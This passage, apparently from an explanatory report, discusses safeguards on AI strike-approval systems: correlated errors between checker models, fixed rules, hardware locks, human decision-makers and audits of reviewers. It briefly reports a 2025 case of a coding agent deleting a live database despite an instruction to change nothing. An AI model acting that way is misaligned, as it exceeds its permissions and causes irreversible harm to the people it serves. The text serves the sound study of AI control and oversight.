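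A purpose-built model would probably be less accurate than a frontier model, but it could still be the better second check. Suppose two frontier models each approve 1% of the strikes they should refuse, and make this mistake together ten times as often as independent models would. They will both approve 10 in 10,000 of those strikes. Now replace one with a purpose-built model that is wrong 3% of the time, and suppose the two fail together only twice as often as independent models would. The joint rate falls to 1% × 3% × 2, or 6 in 10,000. But if the purpose-built model is wrong 5% of the time and the two fail together three times as often as independent models would, the joint rate is 15 in 10,000, which is worse than with two frontier models.

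Separate data wouldn't remove every link between two models. Cloud cover makes an image hard for any model to interpret, and if the same analysts labelled the images for both models, both could learn the analysts' mistakes. A small team building a secret model might also be easier for one corrupt insider to control than a large company.

Another option is a check that doesn't learn from data. A short program could block any strike within 500 metres of a listed hospital. It can't pick up misconceptions from the web, and the wording of a report can't get it to make an exception. It may also be simple enough to test completely. If its decision depends only on ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,024 combinations to try.

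Ghanem prefers fixed rules and mathematical proofs to learned checkers wherever they are available, but sees their limited coverage as a weakness. A rule about listed hospitals doesn't cover a field hospital that opened yesterday, which a learned model might recognise from the red crosses on its tents. The proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification also has limits, because it relies on assumptions about the hardware and on the specification being right.

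Fixed limits can also restrict what a model can do, which is safer than telling it what not to do. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The vendor responded by automatically separating test data from live data and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but can't act. A strike system could have a lock that the models can't open, or a separate device that disables the weapon outside an agreed area. The NRC gives the comparable example of a timer that doesn't depend on the main software and puts equipment into a safe state.

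None of these measures can determine whether an unusual order is lawful, the question on which models would be most useful and hardest to audit. Under Ghanem's framework for software security, the machine should advise and a person should decide when a mistake would be severe and there is no good independent check on the answer. Ghanem notes that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions often can't be undone, which is if anything a reason to be stricter about weapons. Keeping people in the decision would also preserve some of the protection that Davidson and colleagues fear losing, since anyone planning a coup would still need those people's cooperation.

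An audit also needs to cover the people who review a model's output, because a reviewer who never overrules a model known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing it. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to think it was secure. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, and that auditors plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch.
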